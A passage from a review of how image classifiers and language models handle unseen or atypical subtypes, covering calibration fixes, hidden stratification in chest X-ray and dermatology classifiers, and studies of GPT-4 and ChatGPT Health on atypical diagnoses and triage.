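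The difference was in the same direction on every dataset, although on iNaturalist only three kinds of damage were mild enough for a fair comparison. A likely reason is that damage makes a picture look unlike anything in the training data, while a photograph of an unfamiliar bear is as clear as any other. Su and colleagues didn't test medical images, but if medical classifiers behave the same way, blurred scans would lower their confidence more than clear scans of an unusual form of the disease, even when both caused equally many errors.

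### The number of subtypes in the training data

ImageNet-25 has 117 subtypes of dog in its training data but only one of fungus. ResNet-50's results varied enormously between categories.

| Category | Subtypes in training | Accuracy on familiar subtypes | Accuracy on new subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7% | 91.3% |
| Primate | 12 | 94.7% | 62.0% |
| Fish | 11 | 94.3% | 81.3% |
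| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% | 5.3% |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3% | 19.3% |
| Fungus | 1 | 70.9% | 17.3% |

Across the 25 categories, those with more subtypes tended to show less overconfidence on new subtypes, measured as confidence minus accuracy (rank correlation −0.82). A category's accuracy on familiar subtypes did not help predict this overconfidence once the number of subtypes was taken into account. Accuracy on familiar subtypes was nearly as high for big cats as for dogs.

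The number of subtypes only roughly predicts how much accuracy any one category loses. Fish and primates had almost the same number, but primates lost 33 points and fish lost 13. Accuracy on new types of big cat was barely above the 4% expected from guessing. "Cat" is a separate category in the same task, so the network may have labelled many of the new big cats as cats.

Categories with more subtypes also tend to have more pictures, which could explain the pattern. Su and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-50 on one, two, three or four subtypes per category while keeping the number of pictures per category the same. Accuracy on new subtypes still rose from 26.1% with one subtype to 44.4% with three and 45.8% with four, and the gap in calibration error between new and familiar subtypes shrank from 30.6 points to 22.6.

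Variety in the training data probably also explains the milder results on iNaturalist, where each order had about 137 training species. A new species of beetle is likely to resemble at least one of the beetles in the training data.

### Recalibration, novelty detection and pretraining

The simplest remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. If there are two categories and their scores differ by 2, the top answer has a probability of 88%. Setting T to 2 reduces the difference to 1 and the probability to 73%. The top answer never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

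Su and colleagues chose T using extra pictures of the familiar subtypes, as a developer would have to. For ResNet-50, this reduced the calibration error on new subtypes from 21.7 points to 17.8 on ImageNet-25 and from 19.3 to 8.3 on iNaturalist. A more flexible method that adjusts each category separately did slightly better on ImageNet-25 but worse on the other three datasets they tried.

New subtypes needed a bigger correction. The best T was between 1.2 and 1.7 for familiar subtypes and about 2 to 3 for new ones. Su and colleagues found the higher values by tuning T on the new subtypes themselves, which nobody could do in practice. Those values reduced the calibration error on new subtypes to between 2 and 5 points but raised it on familiar subtypes to about 10 points. A developer would therefore need to know which pictures showed new subtypes to choose the right T for each.

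*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) deals with a related problem, a change in the mix of groups that pictures come from. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels that should include the right one with a chosen probability. The method adjusts for the change by training a second classifier to estimate which group of classes a picture comes from. Su and colleagues point out that such adjustments rely on calibration examples that resemble the new picture, and an unseen subtype has almost none.

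Novelty detectors might identify the new subtypes instead. Su and colleagues tried three. The first used the probability the network gave its top answer, and the second used a total computed from the network's raw scores. The third measured how far a picture's internal representation was from the nearest category average. They calculated how often each detector rated a picture of a new subtype as more novel than a picture of a familiar one, where 50% is chance. On ImageNet-25, the first two scored 72% and 71%. At a false-alarm rate of 5% on familiar pictures, the first detector would catch only 12% to 16% of pictures of new subtypes on the three ImageNet-based tasks, and 6% on iNaturalist.

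The distance detector scored 45%, slightly worse than chance. Neural collapse may explain this. If the network also pulls new subtypes close to a category average, the detector will score an unfamiliar deer that ends up among the vehicles like an ordinary vehicle.

Pretraining helped more. Su and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes and trained only a new final layer on the 25 broad categories. The gap in calibration error between new and familiar subtypes fell from 19.2 points to 12.8, and the distance detector improved from 45% to 75%. Accuracy still fell by 28.0 points on new subtypes, compared with 30.3 without pretraining, so pretraining prevented few of the extra errors but made them easier to anticipate.

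The contrast with damaged pictures almost disappeared too. For each point of accuracy that the pretrained network lost, its confidence fell by 0.52 points on new subtypes and 0.56 on damaged pictures. The apparent insensitivity to new subtypes may therefore be largely a feature of networks trained from scratch on broad labels. Detailed labels alone don't seem to fix it, though. On CIFAR-100 and the BREEDS tasks, networks first trained to name the individual training subtypes had similar calibration gaps to those trained only on the broad categories. The pretrained network had also been trained on hundreds of classes outside the 25 categories, which may be what helped.

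### Measuring atypicality directly

Before these experiments, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had proposed that a model should consider how atypical an input is as well as how confident it is. They defined the atypicality of an input x as

a(x) = −max over y of log P(x|y)

The formula finds the class most likely to produce the input and measures how poorly the input fits that class. A textbook case of a rare disease therefore gets a low score.

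A classifier can be more confident about an atypical case than about a more typical one. Suppose that two equally common diseases differ in one measurement, which averages 0 in the first and 4 in the second and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A patient at 2 is halfway between the averages, so a classifier should give each disease a probability of 50%. A patient at −3 is further from both averages, and even in the first disease a reading of −3 is about 90 times less likely than a reading of 0. But that reading is far less likely in the second disease, so a classifier would choose the first with almost 100% confidence. It would be wrong if the patient had an unusual form of the second disease that it had not been trained on.

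P(x|y) is hard to estimate for a whole photograph, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the network's representation in the layer before the output. They fitted a bell curve to each class, with a separate centre for each class but the same spread for all. The score then depends only on the distance between the photograph's representation and the nearest class average.

They found that models were less accurate and more overconfident on atypical inputs. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that overconfidence rises with atypicality in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Their recalibration method makes the size of the correction depend on the score:

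log P_new(y|x) = φ(a(x)) × log P(y|x) + S_y + constant

Here φ is a curve fitted to held-out data, S_y is an adjustment for each class, and the constant makes the probabilities add to one. When the class adjustments are zero, this is temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input. In that case, if φ is 1 for typical inputs and 0.5 for very atypical ones, an 88% prediction between two classes stays at 88% for a typical input and falls to 73% for a very atypical one.

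In a test on skin lesions, using atypicality improved a classifier's performance across groups with different skin tones, even though the method had no information about skin tone. This is useful because many medical datasets don't record it.

Later experiments exposed a weakness in the score. It uses one bell curve per class, which amounts to a prototype model, and it is essentially the same measurement as Su and colleagues' distance detector. It should therefore flag new subtypes no better than chance in a network trained from scratch, and reasonably well in a pretrained one. The score can identify an input as atypical only if the network's representation keeps what is unusual about it.

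*Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) instead measures closeness to individual training examples, which is nearer to the exemplar account. In 504 publicly available models, accuracy and confidence were lower for inputs with few similar training examples, but they fell at different rates, so calibration was worse for those inputs. Temperature scaling didn't seem to correct this. Because so many models were tested, the problem is unlikely to be limited to a few network designs.

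*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) attributes part of the problem to training, which normally pushes a network towards full confidence on every example, however unusual. The method reduces this pressure for atypical examples. Like Yuksekgonul and colleagues' correction, it needs some atypical examples in the training or calibration data.

In *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration*, Qin, Liu and Nguyen (2024) extended the idea to language models answering medical questions. They had each model rate how typical the scenario was, from 0 to 1, and multiplied its stated confidence by e^(rating − 1). A rating of 1 leaves the confidence unchanged, while a rating of 0.5 reduces 90% to 55%. GPT-3.5's calibration error on questions based on American licensing exams fell from 35 points to 8.

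This is weaker support for the atypicality score than it seems. The multiplier can only lower confidence, and the models were already overconfident, so lowering confidence by the same proportion on every question might have worked just as well. In GPT-3.5, neither accuracy nor calibration error consistently followed the ratings. The multiplier also made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in nine of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Having the models rate each symptom separately improved that separation in eight of the 12, but it helped calibration less in all 12. These models are now old, and newer ones may rate typicality better.

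### Roads in another country and cats in another pose

Developers could also look for changes in a network's internal activity before using it somewhere new. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, tried this on ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, two networks trained on ImageNet. They averaged the activity that 100 pictures of a concept produced in the layer before the output, and scaled the average so that it summed to one. They called this the concept's blueprint, Q. They scaled the activity P for each new picture in the same way and measured its divergence from the blueprint:

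D = Σₖ Pₖ × log(Pₖ / Qₖ)

The sum runs over the units in the layer. D is zero if the two patterns are identical and grows the more they differ. With two units, a blueprint of (0.5, 0.5) and a picture of (0.9, 0.1) give a divergence of about 0.37.

Pictures of Turkish roads had clearly higher divergence than new pictures of Indian roads when the blueprint was made from Indian roads. But sleeping and standing cats had almost the same divergence when the blueprint was made from sleeping cats. Some changes within a class therefore barely affect divergence, and a developer who relied on it could miss them.

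But the cat result may not be a failure, because ignoring pose is useful if the network recognises standing and sleeping cats equally well. Ponde and colleagues did not report accuracy by pose. They also didn't show that the change in roads caused any errors, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes don't include roads. The two sets of road pictures came from different online datasets, so differences in cameras or image processing could have caused some of the shift. The samples were small, and the researchers picked the cat pictures by hand.

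Su and colleagues' results with a distance detector are better evidence that a harmful change can go unnoticed. When they trained networks from scratch, the detector scored new subtypes as no more unusual than familiar ones, but the networks made far more errors on the new subtypes.

### Unseen subtypes and atypical ones

A subtype can be missing from the training data without being atypical. If a classifier learned "bird" from penguins and ostriches, a robin would be an unseen subtype, but most people would consider it more typical than either. Neither BREEDS nor ImageNet-25 selected its test subtypes for being atypical. Many of the new dogs in ImageNet-25 presumably look much like the training dogs, and the classifier labelled 96% of the new dogs correctly.

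The reverse happens too, as with painless heart attacks in records from a ward for the very old. A familiar object can also be atypical because of its surroundings. *Stranger Things* (2026) tests this with objects shown without the things that usually accompany them.

Su and colleagues' results therefore show how classifiers handle new subtypes, and only indirectly how they handle atypical ones. A direct test would have people rate how typical each held-out subtype is of its category, then check whether accuracy falls further on the less typical ones. It would also need to control for how closely each subtype resembles the training subtypes, since the large differences between dogs and bears suggest that resemblance matters a lot.

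The other main limitation is training from scratch, because developers now usually start from a pretrained model. Most of the accuracy loss remained after pretraining on ImageNet, and *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), a later version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's work, also found that pretrained classifiers did noticeably worse on new subtypes. But Su and colleagues did not test large models trained on both images and text, whose training data probably included many of the 3,872 "new" subtypes. Such a model may therefore do much better without being any better at recognising something truly new. Unusual forms of a disease are also less likely than unusual dog breeds to appear in pictures from the web, so large-scale pretraining may help less with patients than with animals.

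## Which cases do medical image classifiers miss?

Medical image classifiers miss some subtypes of a disease because those subtypes are rare. They also do badly on subtypes that are hard to see or often mislabelled, and on those that lack a cue the classifiers have learned to rely on.

### Hidden stratification

A medical image classifier can have a good average score but perform poorly on an unlabelled subtype. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They tested three X-ray classifiers on images that radiologists had sorted into subtypes, and found performance differences of up to 20% on subtypes that matter to patients.

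They scored two of the classifiers by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

| Task | Measure | All cases | An easy subtype | A hard subtype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
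| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 98.1% | Bone far out of place: 99.6% | Subtle fracture: 90.0% |
| Abnormal limb X-ray | AUC | 0.91 | Metal hardware: 0.98 | Worn joints: 0.76 |
| Collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | With a chest drain: 0.94 | Without a drain: 0.77 |

The hip classifier missed only about 12 of 643 fractures, but about seven of those were breaks across the neck of the thighbone, which made up 13% of the cases. It did better (95.7%) on an even rarer kind of fracture lower down the bone, although there were only 29 of those.

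In the limb X-rays, the classifier did best on the rarest of three subtypes and worst on the most common. Screws and plates appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images, but they are easy to see. Joint wear appeared in 43%, but it is often faint and was often mislabelled. When a radiologist checked the labels, only 60% of the images with worn joints were labelled "abnormal", compared with 92% of those with fractures, so the classifier had learned from many worn joints labelled normal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which would make the labels least accurate for the mildest disease.

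Some of the groups of images that classifiers get wrong don't match any category a doctor would name. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) grouped chest X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail and found that errors were concentrated in certain groups. Visible or demographic differences didn't readily explain why.

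### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A lung collapses when air leaks into the space between it and the chest wall. Doctors often treat this by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist looked through its errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain.

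In the test images, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had a chest drain. When the classifier reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the group without. Accuracy matters more in the group without drains, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while one with a drain is usually under control. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also found that performance fell on two large X-ray collections when the test left out images with drains.

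Doctors would not call a collapsed lung atypical for having no chest drain, since every case starts without one, so such cases are unusual only in the training data. In an emergency department, nearly all undiagnosed collapsed lungs will have no drain. This subtype made up a fifth of the class in the test images but would make up almost all of it there, which is an extreme within-class shift.

### Too few examples, or a shortcut?

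Two problems could explain the gap between 0.94 and 0.77. The classifier may have seen too few collapsed lungs without drains to learn what they look like. Or it may have learned a shortcut, a cue that goes with the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. Here the cue would be the drain, and its absence could lower the score even if the classifier can detect the collapse itself.

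If a classifier uses drains as a shortcut for detecting collapsed lungs, it should raise false alarms in patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung. A scarcity of training examples gives no reason to expect these false alarms, so such patients help to tell the two explanations apart. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of one classifier's false alarms were on images with drains, when about 16% would be expected if drains made no difference.

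In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) tested whether a classifier that relies on drains can still detect a collapsed lung. They built a training set in which 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others had none. If the two classes are equally common, a drain alone implies a 75% chance of a collapsed lung, and no drain implies a 25% chance. A classifier that fits these data will triple the odds of a collapsed lung when it detects a drain and divide them by three when it doesn't.

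Arithmetic can undo this. Suppose a patient without a drain scores 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying by three gives 2 to 1, or 67%. A patient with a drain and a score of 60% has odds of 3 to 2. Dividing by three gives 1 to 2, or 33%, so the first patient now ranks above the second.

Kina and Petersen fitted a correction of this kind separately for images with and without drains. They applied it to DenseNet, a common image classifier, and to two large models pretrained on medical images. In the table, the drain "fits" when the sick patients have one and the healthy patients don't, and it "misleads" when the reverse is true.

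| Classifier | AUC, drain fits | AUC, drain misleads | After correction, fits | After correction, misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.995 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

An AUC of 0.23 is much worse than guessing and means that DenseNet usually ranked a healthy patient with a drain above a sick patient without one. The correction contains no information about lungs, so the rise to 0.73 must come from signs of collapse that the network was already detecting. The shortcut therefore caused most of the failure. Scarcity may explain some of the rest, since the network had only 2,307 training images.

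The pretrained models relied on drains less, but still relied on them. The correction also went too far for both, as they ended up doing better when the drain was misleading. The test had only 100 images, and another classifier, itself imperfect, had supplied the drain labels. In practice, the method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

Zhao and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut during training. A clinician warned a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, that drains might mislead the classifier. The agent trained a drain detector, used it to label the training images, and rebalanced them so that drains were no longer correlated with the disease. It also penalised the network for retaining information about drains. The share of misses that Zhao and colleagues attributed to the absence of a drain fell from 84% to 32%. On patients without drains,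 AUC rose from 0.701 to 0.898 at a hospital in Nagoya, and from 0.817 to 0.861 and from 0.873 to 0.963 on two public collections.

These gains don't show which problem the agent fixed, because rebalancing also gives more weight to the scarce cases. At its default threshold, the new classifier still caught only 68% of collapsed lungs without drains. In the classifier's user guide, the agent defended this threshold by saying that a missed collapsed lung does more harm than a false alarm, but that is a reason to lower the threshold.

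### Classifiers with no drain gap

Some classifiers detect collapsed lungs equally well in patients without chest drains. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial product trained to detect 124 findings, including drains. For ordinary collapsed lungs, its AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, also reported similar performance with and without drains, for a system that locates the lungs and then examines the most suspicious patches.

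Seah and colleagues credit the detailed labels, since a classifier with a separate label for drains is less likely to confuse a drain with a collapsed lung. They point out that the largest drop, to 0.968, was in patients who weren't upright, the only one of their four subgroups without its own training label. But collapsed lungs are also harder to see in these patients, so the drop is weak evidence for the explanation. The company that sells the product paid for the study, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. Only 65 of the ordinary collapsed lungs had no drain. Still, Oakden-Rayner was a co-author, and the result makes it likely that the drain gap can be avoided.

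Models that classify skin images can use ink as a shortcut. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious spot with purple or blue ink before a biopsy, so ink is correlated with cancer in the data. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) added coloured dots to artificial pictures of plain skin and confirmed that such marks affect predictions of cancer. Changing only the cue tests for a shortcut more cleanly than comparing groups of patients, who may differ in other ways.

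### Skin cancer on darker skin

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of skin tone. Its image collection, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), contains photographs of 656 skin lesions. All were biopsied at Stanford's clinics between 2010 and 2020, so the diagnoses didn't depend on judging the lesions by eye. Skin tone was recorded on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very light) to type VI (very dark). The researchers matched patients of types V and VI with patients of types I and II as closely as possible by diagnosis, age, sex and photograph date.

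They then tested three classifiers that separate cancers from harmless lesions. They could retrain only two of them, using DDI images. The table gives AUCs.

| Classifier | Its original test | DDI, light skin | DDI, dark skin | Light skin, retrained | Dark skin, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

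On dark skin, DeepDerm did no better than guessing. Even on light skin, all three models scored far below their original results, so skin tone accounts for only part of the decline. DDI is difficult for everyone because all its lesions were biopsied, and harmless lesions get a biopsy only if they look suspicious. It also includes uncommon diseases. When these were removed, ModelDerm's AUC on all skin tones rose from 0.65 to 0.74 and its gap between light and dark skin disappeared, but the other two models still had a gap.

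Retraining on varied images closed the gap in this study, but the retraining and test photographs came from the same Stanford clinics, so the classifiers may have partly adapted to how those clinics take pictures. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, found that without such images, three training methods meant to help groups on which a classifier performs poorly didn't close the gap. The methods had no skin-tone labels, so they used the source of each image as a substitute.

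### Newer skin classifiers

Images of dark skin are still scarce. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) combined the public collections into 1.1 million images, of which 5.8% show skin of types V and VI.

Recent models give mixed results. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, found that the average AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025) reports that the diagnostic accuracy of SkinGPT-4, a model that describes skin images in words, differs by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin. But *DermINO* (2025) reports that the model it introduces performs steadily across all six skin types.

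*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) compares models by their accuracy on the skin type each handles worst. On a large online collection, SkinGPT-R1 scored 41.4%, on the lightest skin, while MedGemma 1.5 scored 28.1% and LLaVA-Med 9.8%, both on the darkest. On DDI, SkinGPT-R1's worst-group score was 7.1%. A model that inaccurate is unreliable even if its accuracy varies little between skin types. The online collection is a weaker test than DDI because biopsies didn't confirm its cancers.

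Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues argue in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) that unfamiliar diseases matter more to accuracy than skin tone does. They averaged accuracy over the categories so that each counted equally. A network trained on skin cancers scored 0.62 on familiar kinds of lesion and 0.21 on a collection mostly of rashes, infections and other conditions it hadn't been trained on. Across four models, the accuracy gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups on DDI was 0.10 to 0.18, and the lightest-skinned group sometimes scored worst.

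The first result is convincing, but it concerns new diseases rather than unusual forms of known ones. The second is nearly uninformative because each group had only 55 to 77 test images, of which perhaps 15 to 20 showed cancer. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.12 between the best and worst of three such groups, even if a model were equally good on all of them. The study therefore can't show whether performance differs by skin tone.

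Some of the gap may come from the threshold a model uses, as it did with chest drains. In *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025), networks that outline patches of psoriasis did much worse on darker skin. Choosing a separate threshold for each skin type improved the overlap with the correct outline by up to 31% on the darkest skin, without retraining.

Divisions other than skin tone also matter. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared groups by age, sex and the lesion's place on the body. Even for its best method, accuracy averaged over lesion types fell from 74.5% overall to 49.4% in the worst group.

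### Are these cases simply harder?

Some subtypes are difficult for people too, and a classifier can't detect what the image doesn't show. A collapsed lung may be invisible on an X-ray when the patient is lying down. Inflammation looks less red on dark skin, so doctors underdiagnose it there or score it as milder, according to *CAMEO* (2026).

Daneshjou and colleagues measured how much of the skin-tone gap this might explain by showing the DDI photographs to three dermatologists and taking their majority vote. The dermatologists caught 72% of cancers on light skin (about 35 of 49) and 59% on dark skin (about 28 of 48). DeepDerm caught about 34 on light skin but only 11 on dark skin. Difficulty that people share could explain a drop like the dermatologists', but DeepDerm's was more than three times as large. After retraining, the classifiers did better than the dermatologists on dark skin,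 so the photographs contained enough information to do better than DeepDerm had.

Difficulty explains even less of the gap in detection between collapsed lungs with a drain and those without. A drain is meant to shrink the collapse, so treated lungs may be harder to spot. Consistent with this, once Zhao and colleagues' classifier relied less on drains, it caught 55% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 68% of those without.

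Classifiers can also learn human mistakes from their labels. If dermatologists label training photographs by eye, they will mark the cancers they overlook on dark skin as harmless, and the classifier will learn to overlook them too. The same mistake in a test set hides the failure, because the classifier is scored as correct for repeating it. Seah and colleagues warn that their radiologists may have missed faint collapses in patients who were lying down, in which case the true drop in performance for those patients is larger than the measured one.

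Whether a classifier misses an abnormality on a breast X-ray seems to depend more on how the abnormality looks than on who the patient is. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that a classifier was more likely to miss architectural distortion, in which the tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern, even after adjustment for race, age and breast density. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with misses, although density did affect false alarms. A hospital that compared this classifier's misses only by race would therefore have overlooked its weakness on architectural distortion.

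## Do language models miss atypical presentations?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do miss some atypical presentations. But no published study seems to have tested a current model on both typical and atypical cases of the same disease, so it isn't clear that models do worse on the atypical ones. Several studies that look relevant instead tested how well models judge urgency or cope with missing information.

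Language models might well do better than the image classifiers. An X-ray classifier learns mainly from labelled images, while a language model's training text probably includes textbooks that mention painless heart attacks, as well as case reports, which doctors tend to write about unusual patients. But a model that answers "yes" when asked whether a heart attack can be painless may not suggest one when an 80-year-old complains of nausea and tiredness.

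### GPT-4 and 25 atypical cases

*Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (Shikino et al., 2024) was an early test of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It used 25 descriptions of real patients with atypical forms of common diseases. GPT-4 received each patient's history, examination findings and test results, and had to list possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. A Japanese medical journal had published the cases only a week before the test, so GPT-4 is very unlikely to have trained on them. Two physicians graded each case from 1 (closest to typical) to 4 (markedly atypical).

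The right diagnosis came first in 3 of the 25 cases. The table shows the results by grade.

| Grade | Cases | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least atypical) | 6 | 1 (17%) | 4 (67%) |
| 2 | 9 | 2 (22%) | 4 (44%) |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 (25%) |
| 4 (most atypical) | 6 | 0 | 1 (17%) |

The last column adds up to 10, but the paper gives a total of 11. Its case-by-case list has five correct answers in grade 1 rather than four. The extra case matters because Shikino and colleagues reported a top-five difference between grades 1 and 2 and grades 3 and 4 that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). A standard chi-squared test gives that value for 9 of 15 cases against 2 of 10. With 8 of 15, p is about 0.10, which would not normally count as significant.

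The grades also contained different diseases. Asthma and a drug-induced gut inflammation were in grade 1, while rectal cancer, leukaemia and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery) were in grade 4. GPT-4 didn't list the dissection among its top five diagnoses, but there was no typical dissection to compare it with, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 missed it because it was atypical.

Shikino and colleagues cite earlier work in which ChatGPT diagnosed over 90% of typical presentations correctly, but that work used different cases, and the choice of cases can make a large difference. In another study they cite, GPT-4 included the right diagnosis in its top five for 81% of the case reports from one Japanese hospital. Shikino and colleagues' own 25 cases were probably harder than most, because doctors had first misdiagnosed the patients.

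### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health rated too mild

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They then made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, adding or leaving out a misleading remark (such as a friend's assurance that it was nothing serious), and adding or leaving out an obstacle to getting care.

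For each of the 960 resulting prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had decided beforehand which answers were acceptable.

Four of the vignettes were clear emergencies. In 33 of the 64 responses to them (51.6%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This is undertriage, or recommending less urgent care than the case requires. But the four vignettes covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

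| Condition | Undertriaged, with test results | Undertriaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, aortic dissection and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction). It did not undertriage any of them in 128 responses.

ChatGPT Health recognised both the asthma and the ketoacidosis but misjudged how urgent they were. The asthma attack was also quite typical, since the patient was wheezing and had used an inhaler four times without relief. This doesn't match the pattern in doctors, who recognise the textbook case and miss the unusual one, as closely as it seems to.

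The asthma attack was atypical only as an emergency, a class with more obvious examples such as stroke and anaphylaxis. That makes it a case of hidden stratification, but we can't infer from it whether ChatGPT Health would miss an atypical stroke.

ChatGPT Health's explanations give some idea of what went wrong. In one asthma response, it described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but discounted it because the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure and the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model does badly when the danger lies in how the illness may develop rather than in the patient's current state. This is a plausible guess based on only two conditions.

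The 51.6% is also not an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health undertriages emergencies in general. Sixteen variants of one vignette are much less informative than 16 different patients, and the rate depends mostly on which emergencies the researchers chose to write about. It would be 16% (5 of 32) if the asthma cases were excluded, or 17% (33 of 192) if they were kept and the textbook emergencies were added.

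ChatGPT Health also recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses to patients who could have stayed at home. Ramaswamy and colleagues see a tendency towards the middle of the scale, perhaps because extreme cases are scarce in the training data. However, errors on cases at either end of a four-point scale can only go towards the middle, so their direction alone is no evidence of such a tendency.

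### A crisis banner that normal blood tests switched off

ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to a suicide crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner with seven scenarios of suicidal thoughts. They used two versions of each scenario, making 14 vignettes, and tested each vignette in 16 variants. The banner appeared for only four vignettes and did not appear in any variant of the other ten.

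In one vignette, the patient had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results. Blood tests don't measure suicide risk, so this is a clear failure.

The banner was also less reliable when a patient had a method in mind, which doctors generally treat as a sign of greater danger. It appeared for one of the six vignettes with a method and three of the eight without one, but with so few vignettes, that difference could be due to chance. The banner is a platform feature that a separate program may control, so its absence doesn't necessarily reflect the language model's assessment of the patient.

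### How the answer format changed the score

Ramaswamy and colleagues required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and give a confidence score, and they didn't let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated how much this format affected the results. They gave the basic variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six models newer than the one behind ChatGPT Health: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

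They used four formats. The first was the original prompt. The second kept its wording but let the model answer freely. The third presented the same facts as a patient might describe them and also let the model answer freely. The fourth used the patient's wording but required a single letter. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as graders, assigning each free answer one of the four letters. The table shows how many responses to the four emergency vignettes recommended the emergency department, with both counts where the graders disagreed.

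| Vignette | Original prompt | Original wording, free answer | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with results | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
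| Undertriaged overall | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

The newer models undertriaged in 17% of responses in the original format, but in 50% when patients described their symptoms in everyday language and the models answered freely. With the same patient messages, the rate fell to 21% when the models had to answer with a letter.

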